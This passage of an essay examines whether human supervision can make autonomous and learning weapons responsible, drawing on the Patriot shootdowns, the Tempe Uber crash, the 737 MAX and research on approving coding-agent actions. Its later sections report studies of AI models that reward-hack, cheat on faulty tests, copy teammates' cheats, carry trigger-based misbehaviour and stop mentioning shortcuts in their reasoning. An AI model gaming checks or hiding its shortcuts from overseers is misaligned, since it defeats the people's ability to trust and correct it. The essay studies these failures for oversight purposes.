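Matthias adds an engineering reason. Some systems learn by trial and error while in use, a method called reinforcement learning. Even if the lift's average performance can be proved to approach the best possible, the lift will make mistakes while it learns. Neural networks, which store what they learn as a large table of numerical weights, are also hard to inspect. Testers can give a network examples and check its output, but Matthias argues that they cannot see directly what it has learned or, more importantly, what it has failed to learn.

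One objection is that tests can still produce good statistics on a gun's error rate without anyone inspecting its programming or supervising its learning. Suppose a gun goes through 3,000 independent trials that resemble the situations in which it will be used, and never fires at the wrong person. A standard calculation gives 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about one in 1,000, because a gun with that error rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a mistake (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05).

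This would not satisfy Matthias, who says in a footnote that even if 97 percent of lifts operate within 1 percent of their best performance, the statistic guarantees nothing about a particular error and so does not settle who is responsible for it. Lambert can't give the same reply, because he accepts statistical knowledge in the case of the tossed coin. He needs to explain why it is not enough in the case of the gun.

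Simpson and Müller explain how such statistics could support a system of responsibility. They suggest that regulators set a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that a system must reach, as they do for bridges and drugs. Suppose regulators allow an antimalarial drug to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. Only the figures for many patients, not one patient's hallucinations, can show that the drug is defective. For a weapon, the public authorities would answer for setting the level, the engineers for meeting it, and the commanders for using the weapon only in the conditions it covers. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame for some wrongful deaths.

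Their scheme works for drugs because the next tablet has the same composition as the ones in the trial. A weapon that keeps learning is more like a drug that changes its composition in the bottle. If the depot robot passes 3,000 trials on Monday and revises its criteria four times by Friday, the trials tested an earlier version of the robot. Simpson and Müller suggest that their account fits machines that cannot revise the goals their programmers set. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) similarly argues that the draft text under negotiation in Geneva places too much confidence in testing systems that can evolve beyond what the tests cover.

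The army could retest the depot robot after every revision and block any revision that failed. That might well work, but people would then be deciding which lessons take effect, so the robot's learning would no longer be outside human control. For machines that continue to learn, testing thorough enough to defeat premise 3 is one way to meet Lambert's demand.

A machine that learned without oversight and then stopped changing is a harder case for Lambert. Its owners could test it for years, and might come to know it better than a hastily written conventional program. Lambert could reply that tests measure how often known kinds of behaviour occur, but do not reveal the full range of possible behaviour. The gun passed 3,000 trials without a fault, but it could still respond disastrously to a situation that nobody thought to stage. He would be right, but complicated programs written by hand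 also surprise their programmers, so the problem isn't specific to learning. Premise 3 is therefore much more convincing for machines that learn in the field than for machines that people freeze, test and approve before use.

### Watching badly trained troops

Lambert defends premise 4 by comparing robots to soldiers. He writes that it could be irresponsible to use systems, "or indeed troops", that someone supervises from the outside but whose reliability nobody can guarantee because they were poorly educated or trained. For example, an officer who follows a barely trained platoon through binoculars, and can call it back by radio, would see what the platoon has done so far. But to know what it might do when it meets a frightened crowd, the officer would also have to know how the soldiers were trained.

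The guard at the depot also cannot tell from the screen what the robot's next revision will make it do. Long observation can produce statistics, much as testing does, but these also lose their value when the robot changes.

However, the comparison supports somewhat less than Lambert wants. Armies do not have "full control" over what recruits learn. They choose the training, examine the results and keep unfit soldiers away from the front. If that is enough to make it responsible to send soldiers into battle, the analogy supports control over what goes into a robot's learning and what comes out, without requiring anyone to follow every step in between. To justify full control, Lambert would have to add that robots need stricter control than soldiers because they cannot answer for their actions.

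### What a secular reader could accept

Lambert bases his ethics on "anthropological non-contradiction", the principle that it makes no sense to build technology to serve people if it diminishes what people are. He describes human beings as free, responsible, and capable of fraternity, compassion and forgiveness. Drawing on the philosophers Emmanuel Levinas and Paul Ricœur, he argues that meeting an enemy face to face can move someone to show mercy and interrupt the violence, and that a war fought by machines removes such opportunities.

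The argument from compassion may be a reason to oppose robot warfare, but it does not support the distinction between strong and weak supervision. A gun that runs a program fixed entirely by engineers has no more compassion than one that keeps learning. If we accept the argument, it counts against both guns, and perhaps against high-altitude bombing too.

The idea that delegation empties an act of its content is more relevant, because it concerns the link between what someone decides and what then happens. A secular reader could accept a weaker version, that I did not choose a result if it has no connection to what I intended. The idea also doesn't depend on the claim that being killed by a machine is especially undignified. Lambert declines to argue from that claim, and says that a low-flying pilot who drops napalm shows as little respect for human dignity as an innovative robot does.

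In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) distinguish three jobs a human controller might do: prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, make sure somebody is legally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. The first two are enough to motivate Lambert's four premises. An army has an interest in avoiding weapons that might attack its own side, and Lambert expects states to agree on this fairly easily. Lambert (2022) also points out that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. It is hard to see how a reviewer could do so for a weapon that will later teach itself new ways of choosing targets.

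But safety alone would not make strong supervision an absolute minimum. Simpson and Müller would permit a robot if it put noncombatants at less risk than an all-human force would and kept that risk as low as technology allows. If a weakly supervised weapon somehow met both conditions, someone who cared only about casualties should prefer it to soldiers. Lambert would still reject it because he thinks replacing soldiers with machines that feel no anger or fear, for that reason, shows a loss of confidence in human beings. He would rather give the soldiers a better moral education.

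Refusing to use self-learning weapons could also put a country at a disadvantage if its enemy used them. In his 2022 paper, Lambert describes a dilemma in which a country either gives up such weapons and endangers its security, or uses them and risks losing control of them. He proposes international control of these weapons before they spread, backed by shared intelligence to detect threats, possibly modelled on the organisation that monitors nuclear tests. That may be the best policy, but it would do little to help a government whose enemy has already deployed a learning swarm. Such a government would have to decide whether being able to answer for its weapons is worth a greater risk of defeat. Lambert thinks it is, because a country that wins by giving up its humanity has lost something too. Somebody who thinks a government's first duty is to keep its citizens alive could accept all four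 premises and still disagree.

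## Supervision during operation and its limits of time and attention

Lambert argues that people cannot tell what a robot will do next by watching it. A defender of the stop button could answer that the guard at the depot doesn't need to predict anything if they can stop the robot once it starts to go wrong. Whether that works depends on how quickly people react and how well they keep paying attention.

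### The time a supervisor needs

A human on the loop has to complete four steps to prevent harm: notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide whether to intervene, and act. All of them have to fit between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm itself:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The time to act includes any delay before the machine responds. In Trabucco's example, the operator of a Reaper drone has fifteen seconds. An operator who needs three seconds to notice the alert, six to read the map, four to decide and one to press the button finishes with a second to spare. If a confusing map takes eight seconds to read, the operator is too late. The inequality also has to hold when the operator is slower than usual, because someone who usually needs ten seconds but takes twenty when tired will miss some deadlines.

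The consequences of a missed deadline depend on what the machine does when nobody responds. The Reaper fired when its operator didn't respond in time. If its designers had made it hold fire instead, the same delay would have lost a target without killing anyone.

In missile defence, holding fire can also be deadly. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) on the Patriot, an American system that fires interceptors at missiles and aircraft, give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven minutes for another. According to the slides, failing to launch an interceptor could lead to thousands of deaths, while launching one by mistake might lead to fewer than ten. A crew that believes those figures has a good reason to let the machine fire.

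Lambert recognised in 2017 that a supervisor may run out of time, and thought that in critical but frequent situations the supervisor might only observe the damage. Supervision can then be a "lure" (probably a translation of the French *leurre*, a decoy or illusion). Lambert adds that such situations become hard to distinguish from cases where the human is out of the loop.

This is awkward for his classification, because the same ship's gun, operated by the same sailor, might be strongly supervised when it fires at a slow aircraft and weakly autonomous when it fires at a fast missile.

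### One supervisor, many machines

The shortage of time gets worse when one person supervises several machines. Suppose an operator watches N robots, each robot raises an alert every 300 seconds, and each alert takes 20 seconds to judge. The alerts then take up this share of the operator's time:

N × 20 / 300

With ten robots, the operator is busy 67 percent of the time. With fifteen, the operator has no free time, and with twenty, judging the alerts would take 133 percent of the operator's time. Twenty robots raise 240 alerts an hour and the operator can judge 180, so the operator must either ignore a quarter of them or cut each judgment from 20 seconds to 15.

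If alerts from ten robots arrive at random, about two in three will arrive while the operator is dealing with another one. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 20 seconds before the operator looks at an alert. With fourteen robots, the average wait is 140 seconds. This wait is added to the time taken by the four steps in the inequality, and even with ten robots it would be longer than the Reaper operator's fifteen seconds.

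An attack would be worse still, because it could set off many alerts at once. If all ten robots raise an alert in the same second, the operator reaches the last one after three minutes. Swarms of the kind Lambert discussed in 2022 could also attack several places at the same time.

These figures are only illustrative, and they overstate the operator's performance because they don't account for judgment getting worse over the shift.

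### Automatic and deliberate reasoning

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, applies a common distinction in psychology to the supervision of weapons. Automatic reasoning is fast and handles routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. Deliberative reasoning is slower, needs attention and memory, and gets worse under stress or time pressure. Sharkey, a roboticist who then chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks people need to deliberate before they can tell whether a target is legitimate, but automatic reasoning starts first.

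It suppresses doubt, so people treat an ambiguous object that resembles a target as a definite one. It also invents intentions, so someone who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. It ignores missing evidence, so a man firing a rifle looks like an enemy to anyone who fails to look around and see the wolf hunting his goats. Finally, it is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

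Sharkey uses this account to judge five levels of human control over weapons.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
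| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a human | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, even though the weapon cannot fire without permission, partly because of an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate.

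Level 4 applies Lambert's supervision of piloting to the choice of targets. Sharkey also objects that an attack at this level goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, which undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians. He would therefore reject some weapons that meet Lambert's minimum, however well people controlled their programming.

Sharkey may separate automatic from deliberative reasoning too sharply. He himself says that we could not function without automatic reasoning, and experienced pilots and firefighters often decide well in seconds. But they usually learn to do this from many cases in which they soon find out whether they were right. The supervisor of a reliable weapon sees few errors and may never find out which approvals were mistakes.

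Sharkey considers five conditions necessary for meaningful control, and a stop button meets only one of them, the ability to abort an attack quickly. Under the other four, the operator must know the target area fully at the time of the attack, be able to notice and respond to changes since the attack was planned, think actively about the attack, and have enough time to deliberate.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

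During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Both times, the crews were watching and had the power to stop the system.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot missile system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, learned from an engineer that its control logic came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, far more crowded airspace, and the army at first told crews not to use automatic mode there. It changed this policy after using the mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

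On 22 March 2003, a Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that the American crew fired in self-defence on the system's recommendation, killing both people on board.

Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot, so they had crews put the launchers on standby, but they left the system in automatic mode. Less than two weeks later, electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for the crews to prepare, but the system fired by itself. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

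Sharkey attributes both shootdowns to the demands of vetoing an attack quickly. That explanation fits the Tornado case better than the F-18 case. In the F-18 case, the officer who readied the launchers did not know or did not remember that the order would start an attack, so the failure was in the officer's understanding of the machine. An army inquiry found that the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight, because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

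The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile defense system was well suited to heavy missile attacks but not to the 2003 Iraq war. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those thirty days, more than 4,000 for each missile.

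At that ratio, even a very accurate system can give dangerous advice. If it misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it will report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings will be wrong. Yet the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

As well as weak supervision, the board blamed the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft and the poor links between batteries and other air-defence systems. The Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. But the case for having a supervisor is that other parts of a system sometimes fail.

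Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. That rate led a general to ask the U.S. Army Research Laboratory to study the human side of the incidents. The general wanted to know how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training had made this harder. An army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had withered.

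Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that reliable supervision of such a complex system is in many respects unreasonable to expect of anyone. He is not neutral, since he had warned the army about automatic mode in 1992 without success. But the Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

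### The test car in Tempe

A supervisor can also fail when there is enough time to intervene. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, looked up about a second before impact and braked only afterward. The safety board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

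The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for doing little about automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and it rarely checked its recordings of operators in the car. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

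Uber had put a person in the car without making sure that the person could do the job. Ben Green found the same mistake in public policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argued from existing research that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and give a false sense of security.

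A judge who reads a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk has much more time than a Patriot crew, so Green's findings suggest that extra time would not solve the whole problem. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before using the algorithm. It is not clear that either the Patriot's automatic mode or Uber's single operator would have met this requirement.

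### Approving what an AI agent does

More recent evidence comes from coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many of them ask permission before they act, which resembles Sharkey's level 3.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports the largest experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests.

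Anthropic ran the same commands past "auto mode", an automated check that blocks risky actions, and it stopped 89 percent of them. The humans caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding all 1,053 people to the automated check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. The reviewers did worse than usual on the commands the machine missed, though people often hope that human review will catch those.

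Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, which may have made them careless. But ordinary users also approve 97 percent of permission requests in Claude Code. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to important systems.

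In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report a smaller experiment on how people check finished work. They gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it visibly failed an automatic check, and in others it passed the check but contained a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but in the first round they found and fixed only 28 percent of the silent defects.

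Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a participant missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. People who caught a defect spent nearly eleven minutes on the task, compared with about six for those who missed it, though some of that difference may be time spent repairing the code.

Scrutiny also faded quickly. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a single correct task came in between. The groups were small, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop fits Hawley's account of vigilance.

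*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. This is worrying because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The survey cannot show why, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

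Engineers call this approval fatigue, and it makes the number of requests itself a safety problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards, one that refers five actions a day to a human and one that refers five hundred. The second may be less safe because it wears the reviewer out, although most people would choose it. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. If a fresh reviewer catches 17 percent of dangerous commands and a tired one catches 5 percent, the safeguard with five referrals catches more as long as those five include the dangerous command more than about 30 percent of the time.

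An attacker could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Where supervision helps

Human supervision still has some value despite these limits. If Anthropic's testers had been the only safeguard, they would have stopped about one dangerous command in seven. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions had performed. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may account for part of the gain, but the result is encouraging for such a simple measure.

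Knowledge of the work also mattered. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An army could conclude that a supervisor of weapons should understand air defence, and that hours at the console are no substitute. After 2003, the US Army began to train Patriot crews on incidents like the two shootdowns and to teach them how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the training is still too short.

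People also seem to engage more when the question deserves their attention. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its individual requests. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but they have probably read it. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but Wu and colleagues note that they also interrupt the agent more often. They may be focusing on the moments that need their attention instead of reviewing every request.

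*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects many ways to help a supervisor. An agent could present a finished unit of work for review, or ask people to record their own view before they see its recommendation. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output, and send a reviewer who misses them for rest or retraining. Much of the support for these ideas comes from research on other kinds of automation, so it is not yet clear how well they work together for AI agents. Some also have drawbacks, since a record of how long each person takes to approve an action is a form of workplace surveillance.

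Supervisors also need the authority to use the stop button. An operator who loses a bonus for every unnecessary stop has a strong reason not to press it, even if it works. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop targets that reward volume alone, and to avoid assigning oversight to anyone who gains when the system's output is accepted.

### Choices made before the shift

Other people settle most of these conditions before operators start work. Designers decide what the display shows and what the machine does if nobody responds. Managers decide how many machines each operator watches and how much training the operator gets. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on military AI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service.

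Lambert insists on control over programming because people need it to know what a machine might do. They also need it to give the supervisor a realistic chance of doing the job. In the Reaper case, changing the rule that silence permits a strike would have helped the operator more than any amount of extra concentration.

But the Patriot counts against the view that strong supervision is enough. Its engineers had fixed its programming, it did not learn new behaviour in the field, and its crews could intervene. By Lambert's definition it was strongly supervised, at least when the crew had time to act, yet it shot down two friendly aircraft. The experiments on coding agents also don't show whether people must control a machine's learning, because they did not compare agents with and without such control.

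Watching alone may be adequate for some machines. If the depot robot is unarmed, moves at walking pace and can do nothing worse than challenge the wrong visitor, a guard can supervise it well because its errors are slow, visible and easy to put right with an apology. Armed robots often act quickly, and nobody can reverse a death. For them, a person with a stop button is a useful safeguard but not a reliable one. A government that relies on the button alone is counting on its operator to be attentive, well informed and quick at a moment that may come once in several years.

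## Faults that supervision during operation does not reveal

Even an attentive, well-informed and quick operator with plenty of time can react only to what the machine does while someone is watching. A mistake in its program, or something it learned in training, may give no sign until it does damage.

The guard at the depot could miss such a fault in several ways. The robot might have started treating people in wheelchairs as intruders, but if a visitor in a wheelchair comes only once a year, the guard may not see the error for months. It might work well in dry weather, then mistake umbrellas for rifles on the first rainy day. Or it might have stopped responding to people who climb the back fence at night, and the guard's screen would show a normal patrol, just as it would if nobody had climbed the fence.

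Lambert thinks admiration makes such faults harder to find. He writes that people dazzled by a machine's performance gradually forget the assumptions behind its program. His example is risk-assessment software that neglects very rare but catastrophic events.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show how a designer's mistaken assumption can leave a trained crew unable to save the aircraft. Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and this changed how it handled when its nose was high. To make it handle like the older models, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could counter this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS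 would push the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing assumed that if MCAS misfired, pilots would recognise the problem as a familiar emergency, a tail motor that won't stop, and quickly switch the motor off. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had tested this assumption without simulating the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

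On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than twenty times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They landed safely after switching off the tail motor, with help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But they did not know the cause, and their note to the mechanics left out some of the most important details.

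Pilots could hardly have discovered the fault by watching. MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the nose seemed too high, so on an ordinary flight it did nothing. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about fifteen fatal crashes over the life of a fleet it expected to grow to thousands of aircraft. That rate is intolerable for an airliner, but low enough that nearly every pilot could have finished a career without encountering the fault.

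Boeing and the FAA had told pilots about MCAS and issued instructions by 10 March 2019, but an Ethiopian Airlines MAX still crashed that day, killing 157 people. The crew switched off the tail motor as instructed, but at their speed they could not move the tail back by hand. When they switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more. American investigators thought the crew had also made mistakes, including poor control of the aircraft's speed.

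As with the Patriot, weak supervision in Lambert's sense was not to blame. A supervisor cannot reliably make up for a mistake by the people who control the program, so Boeing had to correct the mistake in the program. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time they show the nose too high.

### Tay

A machine that learns can also develop faults that no programmer wrote. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American and learned from its conversations on Twitter. Some users tried to corrupt it with racist and sexist talk. Within a day Tay was posting abuse too, and Microsoft took it offline.

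Microsoft had some reason to be confident in Tay. An earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, was talking to about 40 million people in China, and the company had tested Tay with a variety of users. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote afterwards that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. XiaoIce's good record was with different users in a different country, so it was weak evidence of what would happen on Twitter.

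Tay fits Lambert's warning about machines that learn without guidance. A few thousand determined users can make almost anything common in a chatbot's surroundings.

Tay is a limited example, though. Some of its worst messages only repeated what users had told it to repeat, which requires no learning. Watching also did reveal the fault, since anyone could read the messages and Microsoft could switch Tay off. By then the messages were public, which embarrassed Microsoft but killed no one. If an armed robot's behavior drifted in a similar way, it might fire a shot before anyone saw a sign of the fault.

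### Narrow training with broad effects

Bad training data can also cause bad behaviour that, unlike Tay's, does not resemble the data. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI. Yet when the researchers asked the retrained model open questions on other subjects, it sometimes recommended violence or fraud, or asserted that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

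The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in this training data, users requested the code for a computer security class. That model did not develop the wider problem. So an engineer who inspected only the code in the two training sets would have found no difference between them.

A third version of the model is the most worrying for a supervisor. The researchers trained it to write insecure code only when a particular signal appeared in the request. It then gave bad answers to other questions mainly when the signal was present. Someone who watched it for a month without the signal would have seen a well-behaved model.

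A later experiment found a similar pattern in more realistic training. A model learned to cheat on programming exercises of the kind a company really uses, and at about the point where the cheating took hold, its behaviour got worse on all six of the researchers' measures of misconduct. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An overseer who judged it by its conversation would have thought the training had fixed the problem.

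These researchers set out to produce bad behaviour, so their results do not show how often it arises by accident. But the results are a reason not to assume that a small change in what a machine has learned will have only a small effect, confined to the area where the change was made.

### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer more information than the answer alone. In October 2026, Google described a training run that made this reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this run as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

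The training run accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways to get a good grade without doing the task properly. Engineers call this reward hacking. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent during training, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, gives further details. Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small, and Google did not use it to make any product.

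A rough calculation shows how this could mislead an overseer. Suppose the model takes 1,000 shortcuts at the start and mentions 888 of them, leaving out 112. If the number of shortcuts also grows by 26 percent, it takes 1,260 at the end and leaves out 459, about four times as many as before. An overseer who counts only the shortcuts that the model mentions sees a fall from 888 to 801, and may conclude that the training is working.

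An overseer who had only the reasoning to read could not correct this mistake by paying closer attention. They would have to check the actual solutions, or know that the penalty had affected the reasoning. Google's engineers could work out what had happened because they had records of the training and another run to compare it with.

### Cheating that spreads during use

In the retraining examples, engineers changed the model before anyone used it. But a model's behaviour can also change during use, even though its learned parameters stay fixed, because the text it reads affects what it does next. This counts as learning in the broad sense used here.

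Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents whose parameters did not change. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade cheating by tailoring code to the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

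In most of the experiments, the agents were copies of one OpenAI model. When they worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

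Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33 percent of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents read the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. The sentence was true and seems harmless, so a manager reading the instructions would have had little reason to object to it.

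The habit then carried over to new work. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a second problem whose record was empty, and 70 percent of them cheated on it, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time. Restarting the agent removed most of the increase, so the change seems to have been mostly in the conversation.

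Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Nothing in these networks carried a label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But when the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

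The models also differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work, or whether agents would copy other kinds of violation.

Still, the study gives a clear reason to distrust tests of one robot at a time. An army could test a single robot thoroughly, find that it almost never breaks a rule, and then send out a hundred identical robots that share a record of what has worked. The guard watching each robot might then see only that it behaves like the ones around it.

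### What a clean record can prove

A supervisor who has seen thousands of missions without a failure may feel entitled to trust the machine. How much trust the record justifies is partly a matter of arithmetic. The gun that passed 3,000 trials was one case of a general rule. If a machine fails on a proportion p of its missions, and the missions are independent of each other, the chance of n clean missions in a row is

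(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record. For large n, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Suppose an army has 50 armed robots that carry out four missions a day each, or 200 missions in total.

| Clean missions | Failure rate the record supports, with 95% confidence | Time needed at 200 missions a day |
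|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 | 1.5 days |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 15 days |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 5 months |
| 3,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 41 years |

After 15 days without a failure, the army can conclude that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, the same 50 robots would average one failure every five days. If a failure means an attack on civilians, the army needs a much lower rate, and confirming one by observation would take decades.

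Retraining the robots restarts the count of missions. If they learn something new every night, no version completes more than 200 missions. Even if nothing goes wrong, each day's record supports only the conclusion that that day's version fails in less than about 1.5 percent of missions, which would still allow up to about three failures a day.

The army can often reasonably count yesterday's missions as some evidence about today's robot, which may be nearly the same. But someone has to show that the revision did not change the relevant behaviour, and the work of Betley and colleagues suggests that nobody can safely infer this from how small or specialised the new lesson was. The army therefore needs to know what changed overnight, which requires the control over learning that the mission record was supposed to replace.

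The rule of three also assumes that future missions will be like past ones. Suppose the robot always fails when it meets a funeral procession, which happens on one mission in 2,000. It has about a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 missions without meeting one. If the army then moves the robot to a city where it meets a procession on one mission in ten, it will fail on one mission in ten, even though the calculation was right for the old district.

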